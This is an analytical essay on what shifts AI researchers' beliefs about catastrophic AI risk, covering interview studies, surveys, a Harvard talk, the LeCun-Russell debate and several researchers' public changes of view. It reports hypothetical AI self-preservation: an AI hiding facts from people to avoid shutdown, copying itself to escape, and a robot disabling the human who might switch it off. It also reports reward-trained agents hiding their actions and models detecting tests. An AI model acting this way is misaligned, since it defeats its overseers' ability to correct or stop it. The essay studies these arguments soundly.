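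Gates sent cold emails offering payment for a 40- to 60-minute video call about the benefits and risks of AI. Gates explained in a Stanford talk, *Risks from Advanced AI* (2022), that the emails left out the dangers of advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of recipients replied, which skewed the sample towards sociable researchers with some free time or a use for the money.

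The conversations began with what excited and worried people about AI today, then turned to the world in fifty years, which most had never thought about. After that came three main questions:

1. Will AI ever be able to do any human job, even a chief executive's, and if so, when?
2. Suppose someone tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Engineers struggle to turn wishes like this into a mathematical goal, so the system may pursue something other than what they meant. Is that dangerous? Gates called this the alignment problem.
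3. An AI chief executive can't reach its goal if people shut it down, so it has a reason to stop them, perhaps by leaving awkward facts out of a memo. Is that dangerous? Gates called this the problem of instrumental incentives. It requires no survival instinct, only a goal and the ability to plan.

Gates also argued back. When researchers said people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that a system as clever as a human might anticipate this and copy itself to the internet first.

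Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build such AI. Of these, 32% expected it within fifty years and 40% in fifty to two hundred years. At some point, 55 people called the alignment argument valid, while another 40 never accepted it. For the argument about instrumental incentives, the figures were 55 and 36.

These totals are on the high side because they count anyone who agreed with an argument at any point in the conversation. At some point, 58 people called the alignment argument invalid, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. They may have changed their minds while talking, or accepted part of the argument and rejected the rest.

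People who rejected the arguments usually gave a reason. Some expected engineers to solve alignment as a normal part of getting AI to work, or to catch problems in testing. Others pointed out that humans aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. The most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that nobody would design a system's goals that way and that people or other AI systems would supervise it.

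### What the interviewees said afterwards

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

Four people didn't answer, which hardly matters with so many replies. The question allowed only a yes or a no, so nobody knows what changed or in which direction. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. The gap could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that "lasting effect" meant "became more worried". Some people may have left with a clearer idea of why they disagreed.

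Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 of them (41%) said yes. This figure is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated with the conversation. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the share across all 97 was 25%. But some of those 39 weren't asked only because Gates introduced the question partway through the project, so the true share is probably between 25% and 41%.

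People who said they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, which suggests that their initial answer was informative. Of the 19 people who said they had not changed their minds and answered the follow-up, 37% also reported a lasting effect, but none of the 19 did anything new at work.

Interest in working on alignment did not predict action either. Thirteen people had told Gates they might work on it, usually adding that they would need to learn more or find a specific research question. None later reported doing anything new. The 12 people who did report doing something new had either told Gates they would not work on alignment or not answered that question.

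The transcripts contain some evidence that doesn't depend on people's memories. Of the 30 interviewees who said at some point that AI would never reach the level Gates described, nine also estimated when it might. Gates checked four of the nine transcripts, and in all four the estimate came after the "never". That is a real change, but a small one for anyone who moved from "never" to "in more than two hundred years".

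In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy and suggests that the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, apart from the strength of the arguments. Gates says several things probably helped, including a friendly manner, familiarity with AI and a position at Stanford. This view is worth considering because it draws on 97 interviews, but Gates was presumably friendly in all of them, so there are no unfriendly interviews to compare them with. In the canvassing experiment that did vary how well canvassers listened, people liked the good listeners more but didn't find their story more persuasive.

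### What machine learning researchers like to read

Gates then tried to find out which introductions to AI risk appeal to machine learning researchers. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns gave eight essays and talks to about 28 randomly chosen researchers who had published at leading conferences. The participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

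Participants preferred technical material written by machine learning researchers for their peers. Their favourite was the beginning of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard was second to last, and a talk by Carlsmith on the existential risk from AI systems that seek power was last. Gates and Burns thought highly of both and knew that they were popular among people already concerned about AI risk.

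In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction.

Readers of the study's LessWrong version pointed out that liking a text isn't the same as being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so someone could enjoy them, fully agree with them and be no more worried than before. Participants may also have disliked Carlsmith's conclusion rather than his style. The study may therefore not show that safety researchers can persuade machine learning researchers by writing like them.

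The success of Gates's talk counts against that explanation, because the talk is almost entirely about alignment and existential risk. It also reports what other machine learning researchers say about the arguments and answers their objections. The talk could be a better model than Steinhardt's posts for someone who wants to discuss the danger itself. However, the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, although Gates found them quite willing to criticise.

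Reputation may also matter, because the materials carried their authors' names. One reader suspected that a claim that sounds insightful from a respected colleague would sound "speculative" from a stranger, and proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates thought this worthwhile but didn't expect to have the resources. Everyone also went through the materials in the same order, so an early piece could have affected the ratings of later ones.

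Commenters in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether it is honest to raise extinction gradually. One suggested starting with ideas that fit a researcher's existing views, then giving the researcher a few months to think about the implications before mentioning extinction. Another found this alarming, because a method that works equally well for true and false conclusions doesn't make people's beliefs more accurate. The first replied that people given time to think can still reject the conclusion. That defence works only if they also hear the best objections.

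### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of worry?

Many people in AI safety suspect that sceptical AI researchers haven't encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, two-thirds of them academics and about a tenth safety researchers. They reported how well they knew concepts from AI safety and machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

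One of the concepts was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Gates's third question is a specific case of this idea. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of the concept or knew only its name. Another concept was *scalable oversight*, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

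The correlations between familiarity with the research and worry are fairly weak, although Field describes the link as strong and concludes that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with the belief that we can always turn AI off, which means it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Its correlation with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23. Its correlation with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was only 0.09, and 77% of the sample agreed with that statement.

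Selection could produce much of this pattern. Safety researchers know these terms because they work in the field, and many of them entered it because they were worried. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If safety researchers' familiarity with instrumental convergence were 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, and familiarity had no effect on opinions, their presence in the sample would still produce a correlation of about −0.18 between familiarity and the belief that people overstate the risks. This is most of the −0.23 that Field found. Their presence would also account for about half of the −0.30.

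Researchers can also accept or reject an AI safety idea without knowing its name or having read the safety literature. Most respondents barely recognised the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Gates's interviews are a better test of whether sceptics mainly lacked information, because everyone who discussed an argument had it explained to them first. If they did, people new to the subject should have accepted the alignment argument about as often as people who already knew of it, and that is roughly what happened. About 53% of interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment called the argument valid at some point, compared with about 63% of those who had. So unfamiliarity probably does keep some people from worrying, but nearly half of the newcomers never called the argument valid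 even after hearing it.

Some people who reject the arguments have thought about them carefully, as the sceptics in the 2023 project had. One person in Field's survey objected that a reading treated a trend on a graph as a prediction, and noted that extending Moore's law the same way would eventually give transistors smaller than physics allows. More reading about instrumental convergence wouldn't answer that objection.

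Gates's interviewees from higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, and those who accepted both had published more highly cited work on average. These results don't suggest that technical skill leads people to reject the arguments. Gates looked at many such correlations, though, so some could be chance.

Well-informed researchers also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This may be because company researchers have seen more capable systems, or because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work where it would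 start.

Ignorance, selection and considered disagreement therefore all seem to contribute. The evidence that ignorance is the main cause is the weakest, because it comes mostly from a correlation that selection could largely explain. Some researchers may know the arguments well and have more immediate worries, like most of those whose answers Karanam coded.

### A randomised reading experiment

Field's survey also included an experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the same statements again. One text was by Stuart Russell, on why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the near future in vivid and emotional terms. The third was a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, used as a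 comparison, was a magazine article on the misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

After reading, participants were slightly more worried on average, but the change could have been due to chance. The texts had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most plausible. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts have stable worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was so small that it could have missed a text that worked quite well on AI researchers. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, an experiment has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is several times the typical effect of a persuasive message. Participants also spent less than five minutes on their text, which is hardly enough time to overturn a view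 of a whole technology.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer presentation did shift people's estimates, though most of the audience came from outside academia. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and another 13 answering audience questions.

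*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of attendees at the start and end of the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys in a way that allowed their answers to be matched.

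The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people answered in ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
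|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the rise was largest among those who had heard only a little. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

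Newcomers' estimates rose more, but not merely because they had more room to rise, since the groups had started with similar estimates. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern when some listeners have already taken the arguments into account.

The result for experts is much less certain. Only two of the ten moved, both down, which would happen by chance one time in four if each was equally likely to move up or down. Kestin and Soares call the finding tentative but suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. Two people are weak evidence for that explanation. The "experts" had also rated their own exposure to arguments about AI risk, and did not necessarily do research on AI. Only eight of the 89 attendees were faculty or academic researchers of any kind.

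The audience was also unusual. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably already interested in the danger. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, whereas AI researchers gave 5% in answer to a similar question in 2023. About half of the audience is missing from the comparison, and they may have reacted differently.

There was no control group, such as an audience at a talk on another subject that answered the same questions twice. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped to hear, although anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if increases and decreases were equally likely. This makes the overall shift hard to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't show whether the arguments, the speaker or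 the occasion caused it.

Soares also had a stake in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The paper discloses most of its weaknesses, and a biased author could not easily have influenced anonymous answers. It would still be worth having someone else repeat the study, ideally with a second speaker who argues the opposite case. Ideally there would also be a follow-up some months later, because nobody knows whether the 12-point rise among newcomers lasted beyond the day of the talk.

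### No experiment on tone

None of these studies compared a polite version of an argument with a rude one. Field's experiment came closest, but its four texts differed in author and subject as well as emotional intensity, and none was written to insult its readers. A limited search of preprints found no persuasion experiments on AI researchers that randomly varied tone, but it could have missed one.

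Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could write a neutral and a hostile version of one argument about AI risk, randomly assign each participant to read one, and ask for a credence before and after. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 800 people. Field's 1,090 invitations produced 87 people who got past the reading. At that rate, researchers would need to send roughly 10,000 emails, about a tenth of the number that O'Donovan and colleagues sent for their survey.

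Even so, the insults would come from a stranger, not from a colleague.

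## Public disputes about AI risk and the reasons experts give for changing sides

Nobody has run a controlled test of insults between colleagues, but AI researchers have argued sharply in public. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to "Don't fear the Terminator", an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces almost all of the argument that followed in the comments, which Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined.

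### The coffee robot

LeCun and Zador argued that people who fear an accidental AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that the fear doesn't depend on such a drive. A system told to make money on the stock market would have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't make money afterward. Gates later called such incentives "instrumental incentives."

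Russell gave a minimal mathematical version. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a probability *s* of stepping in:

expected reward if the robot leaves the human alone = 1 − *s*

expected reward if it presses the button = 1

The robot presses the button however small *s* is, even though it has no hatred and no survival instinct. Russell wrote that the point "cannot be addressed because it's a simple mathematical observation."

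LeCun replied that the robot would lose interest in its own survival once it had delivered the coffee, that designers would build in safeguards and add more when problems appeared, that people could physically attack a dangerous machine, and that a second machine built to stop the first would win. If the designers' safeguard is a penalty *c* for harming the human, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot presses it only if *s* is greater than *c*. The risk of human retaliation, Zador's main objection, also lowers the value of pressing the button.

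Russell was right about the robot he had described, although LeCun was also right that a sensible designer wouldn't build it. They disagreed about whether designers can think of every penalty they need. Richard Mallah, another commenter, said that there were too many caveats to write down and that there was strong commercial pressure to sell AI before getting it right.

The tone sharpened early. LeCun wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. The passage he pasted quotes Russell as saying that LeCun's view was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun evidently took that as an insult, though the passage doesn't contain the word "stupid".

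Russell then thanked Zador for "clearing that up" and asked, sarcastically, whether 2+2 stops being 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He said arguing against built-in emotions was "completely missing the point". LeCun used the same phrase in reply, but he attributed to Russell the view that survival emotions would make machines dangerous. Russell had just said that this was not his concern.

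Bengio mediated between the two sides. He had already asked LeCun to respond to Russell, and he then summarised each side's argument. He suggested that the two sides might differ mainly over how much risk to accept, since LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. Zador agreed with much of the summary and said that giving machines the right values was important and unsolved, but he still considered killer robots "a distraction from much more serious issues."

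LeCun later offered Facebook as a reassuring example, because it had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell thought this proved his own case, since engineers who weren't stupid had still given a system used by billions of people the wrong goal. They disagreed in the way people do about a safely contained nuclear breakdown, with LeCun seeing a successful correction and Russell seeing a mistake that shouldn't have happened.

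LeCun eventually suggested that the two of them might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's goals and should do so when something goes wrong. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose goals people could not modify. This was useful but hardly a concession, since his first reply had already called for a way to add new goals. Bengio granted that people have more control over machines than over one another, while Russell conceded almost nothing.

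The discussion continued after the sarcasm, and the clearest statement of the disagreement came later. Bengio's summaries and Russell's use of the Facebook example came in between, so the thread can't show whether a gentler argument would have produced that statement sooner. Nobody changed sides. Four years later, LeCun argued against the motion at the Munk Debate, and Bengio, who had mediated in the thread, was on the opposing team.

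### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in May 2023. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave two reasons for leaving, his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he now saw that models like GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and still knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person.

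Hinton also argued that many copies of a model can run on different machines, and when one learns something, the rest can have it immediately, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics. He worried, too, that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon discover that more control helps with almost any goal. Olds had made the same argument in the 2019 thread, so the reasoning was not new, but Hinton's view of the machines had changed.

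In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually, but it didn't change his basic belief that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

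When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He came to think, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

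Bengio's story suggests that an argument can have a delayed effect. Suppose an argument persuades someone that human-level AI, if it arrives, has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe rather than 1%. If that person thinks it has only a 5% chance of arriving within twenty years, their estimate of the risk for that period rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, a change that a survey would barely detect. If they later raise the chance of arrival to 90%, the same argument makes the difference between 0.9% and 9%. These numbers are invented, apart from Bengio's 90%, but they show how an experiment that measures beliefs right after people hear an argument could miss most of the argument's eventual effect.

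Bengio's feelings pushed him both toward and away from worrying about AI risk. He had built his identity on doing something good for humanity, so it was painful to think that his work might be destructive. He says such pain leads people to look for reassuring arguments. But he also had a 20-month-old grandchild and could not ignore what might happen to the child. TIME describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He also cites two influences from colleagues, Russell's book and a talk by Hinton on the advantages of digital hardware, but he credits neither with the change.

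### Christiano in September 2026

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human ratings. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published on 9 September, he wrote that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without human help, and each improvement would then speed up the next, perhaps producing superintelligence within months. The second was that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. This had long seemed possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents showed it was more than theoretical. He said a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had resonated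 with him, and he did not mention personal stakes.

Christiano is unusual in attaching numbers to his views, though the numbers answer different questions.

| Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An AI takeover | No fixed period | 22% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
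| November 2026, interview | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

Christiano's September estimate of a 15% risk within three years is compatible with the 22% he had given in 2023. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) makes it sound like a change of sides by describing him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. He may only have come to expect the danger sooner. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a severe one over the next six to twelve months.

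His one-year estimate roughly doubled between September and the November interview. New evidence could explain the increase, but he had warned in September that his numbers were neither precise nor stable. The higher figure in the lecture also covered more than a takeover, including collateral damage.

### Experts who became less worried

Bengio has also moved in the other direction, telling Fortune in January 2026 that his optimism had grown "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He credited research at LawZero, which he helped create, on an AI system without hidden goals of its own. *Yoshua Bengio Declares 'I'm Now Very Confident'* (Gairola, 2026) quotes him giving the same explanation.

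An expert can believe that a safe design exists without believing that companies will use it. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview from April 2026, reports Bengio's view that racing to have untrustworthy AI models design their successors is absurd. It also reports critics' doubts that his approach is technically sound or will arrive in time. Bengio, like company staff, has a stake in his own approach.

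The LessWrong writer Nathan Young's estimate of AI risk fell from about 5% to about 1%. Young called this a shift in "vibes", wrote the post in about half an hour and still thought AI was probably a very serious issue. By Bayes' rule, the drop would require evidence favouring safety by about five to one, which is a larger change than "vibes" suggests. People who report their beliefs casually may not notice how much those beliefs have changed.

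### Why these accounts are weak evidence of causes

Hinton, Bengio and Christiano all centre their explanations on what AI systems can do. But LeCun and the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys could use ChatGPT and GPT-4 too, and the researchers' median estimate of the danger stayed the same. Impressive systems may have been necessary to change Bengio's mind, but they can't have been sufficient, and his account may leave out whatever made him respond differently from LeCun.

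Bengio also can't isolate what changed his mind, because too much happened at once. Within about six months he saw two new models, revised his forecasts, signed an open letter calling for caution, read the safety literature and heard Hinton's argument, while thinking about a small grandchild. And as the death-penalty experiments showed, people are poor judges of how their own views have changed.

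Scientists who publicly explain why they changed their minds have reason to cite new evidence rather than, say, their friends' growing worry, because evidence is a more respectable reason for a scientist to give. Bengio is more candid than most and says that biases are probably still affecting his thinking.

Famous converts are also an unrepresentative sample of experts. Newspapers report when an AI pioneer becomes frightened, but not when a professor reads the same arguments and still puts the risk at 2%. Counting published accounts would therefore exaggerate how often experts change their minds, and perhaps how often they become more worried.

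None of these experts says that an opponent's courtesy won them over or that an insult held them back. This is consistent with the finding that tone has little effect on belief, but it is weak evidence, since people seldom volunteer that they resisted a good argument because its author was rude, and may not realize they did.

### How plainly to state the danger

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about how to say so. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky put their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2025 essay, Soares argued that speakers are more likely to get a serious hearing if they treat extinction as an obvious and serious threat than if they mention it as if it were embarrassing, which invites listeners to dismiss it. Yudkowsky had gone further in *TIME* in 2023, calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced if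 necessary by air strikes on rogue data centres.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this sort of language did damage. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says this made a backlash inevitable, and that the issue then became polarised and stuck.

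Bengio's 2023 essay says that people who express certainty about doom and people who ridicule the danger as science fiction are equally closed to the chance that they are wrong. It also explains why careful people can disagree about what caution requires. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, following a scientist's rule against making unsupported claims. Leo Szilard followed a decision-maker's rule against ignoring a serious danger, and thought the conservative course was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

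The experiments on tone partly support Soares, since speaking plainly seems to do little harm. In the experiment on false headlines, blunt corrections worked about as well as hedged ones, which is also a reason to doubt that bluntness helps much. The audience at Soares's Harvard talk became more worried on average, but everyone there heard the same version, so nobody knows how a softer one would have affected them.

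Amodei's account of the backlash is harder to test because most of the experiments varied insults rather than alarm. The best support for it comes from Druckman and colleagues, who found that rude television hosts reduced support for their own side. Gates and Burns also found that machine learning researchers disliked texts that dwelt on fear or extinction, though this doesn't show that the researchers found them unconvincing. But public concern could have faded without any backlash. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) points out that people began using AI for work, school and children's parties. Amodei also has a reason to find Yudkowsky's proposals extreme, since they would shut down the company he runs, but he may still be right about them.

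Another argument for bluntness, which the experiments did not address, is that an expert's alarm is itself evidence if listeners hear how alarmed the expert is. If someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe speaks publicly of "important challenges", the public learns almost nothing, and colleagues can't correct an estimate they never hear. Alarm is weak evidence, however, when it comes from someone who would express it whatever happened. Christiano's statement in September carried weight partly because he had a reputation for moderation.

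However, blunt statements can be vague. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident." Gibbs (2026) used most of that sentence as a headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The statement could be true if the chance of dying in an AI accident were about 30%, well below the near-certainty it suggests, because cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths.

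Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, wrote that Christiano expected AI accidents to become the most likely cause of death within months, although the sentence quoted in support gives no date. Wilkins also opened by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds available, leaving out that Christiano gave those odds for a world in which companies build AI as fast and as carelessly as they can. A speaker who wants to be both blunt and understood would do better to give the probability, the time period and the main assumption together.

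Wilkins's larger objection was to Christiano himself, who sits on the board of a company building the technology he fears. Van Eemeren and colleagues would call this a "you too" attack, the kind that Dutch pupils found least unreasonable. It gives some reason to doubt Christiano's sincerity but not his estimate, because AI is equally dangerous whether or not he resigns. He says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

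Other critics object to discussing extinction at all, however politely. Zador said in 2019 that it distracts from more serious problems. LeCun compared it to arguing about the sex of angels, because nobody yet had a design for an autonomous intelligent machine. His objection has weakened as companies have built AI agents that act on their own. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported evidence against Zador's claim. In their three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, reading about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. The participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how governments or funders divide their time.

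### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the day before Christiano's statement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

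Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Marks was speaking in a personal capacity, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Hinton then told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. Semafor also counted Christiano among Coxon's supporters, but Christiano's statement does not mention Coxon.

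Coxon's post was an attack on his employers as well as a warning, since it accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger accepted the warning but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. This is one person's reaction, but it shows that a colleague can agree with a warning even when it comes with an accusation.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning spread so widely when so many similar ones before it had not. One possible reason is that the warning cost Coxon money. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up his Anthropic shares, which protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the company. Someone exaggerating to raise the value of those shares would hardly have given them up, so the sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was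 right.

Newport, a computer scientist and author, used the attention to object, under a headline accusing Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people. He found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before. Colleagues read the replies as honest, but he saw them as an admission that the company was doing something intolerable.

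All this attention isn't evidence that any expert changed their mind about the danger. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it, which describes a belief he already held, and Hinton had been warning about AI since 2023. They were just more willing to say so that week. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think the risk of extinction is above 10%, and that 5 of them have said so in public. If a resignation encourages 25 more of them to speak, the number of public warnings rises sixfold. To a newspaper reader, it would look as if many researchers had changed their minds, even though none had changed their estimate.

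Speaking up can still persuade people later. People outside the companies who had assumed that talk of extinction was marketing now had a reason to reconsider. Inside the companies, employees who had worried privately could see that respected colleagues worried too, which makes it easier to raise the subject at work. Coxon appealed mainly to those employees, urging them to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and to call for different conditions.

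He was asking for action, but his own example shows that action depends only loosely on a change of belief. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his breaking point was competitive pressure together with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said it had become "just a daily fact" of the work that models could detect when they were being tested. Hubinger saw the same technology and agreed that it could kill everyone, but he stayed.
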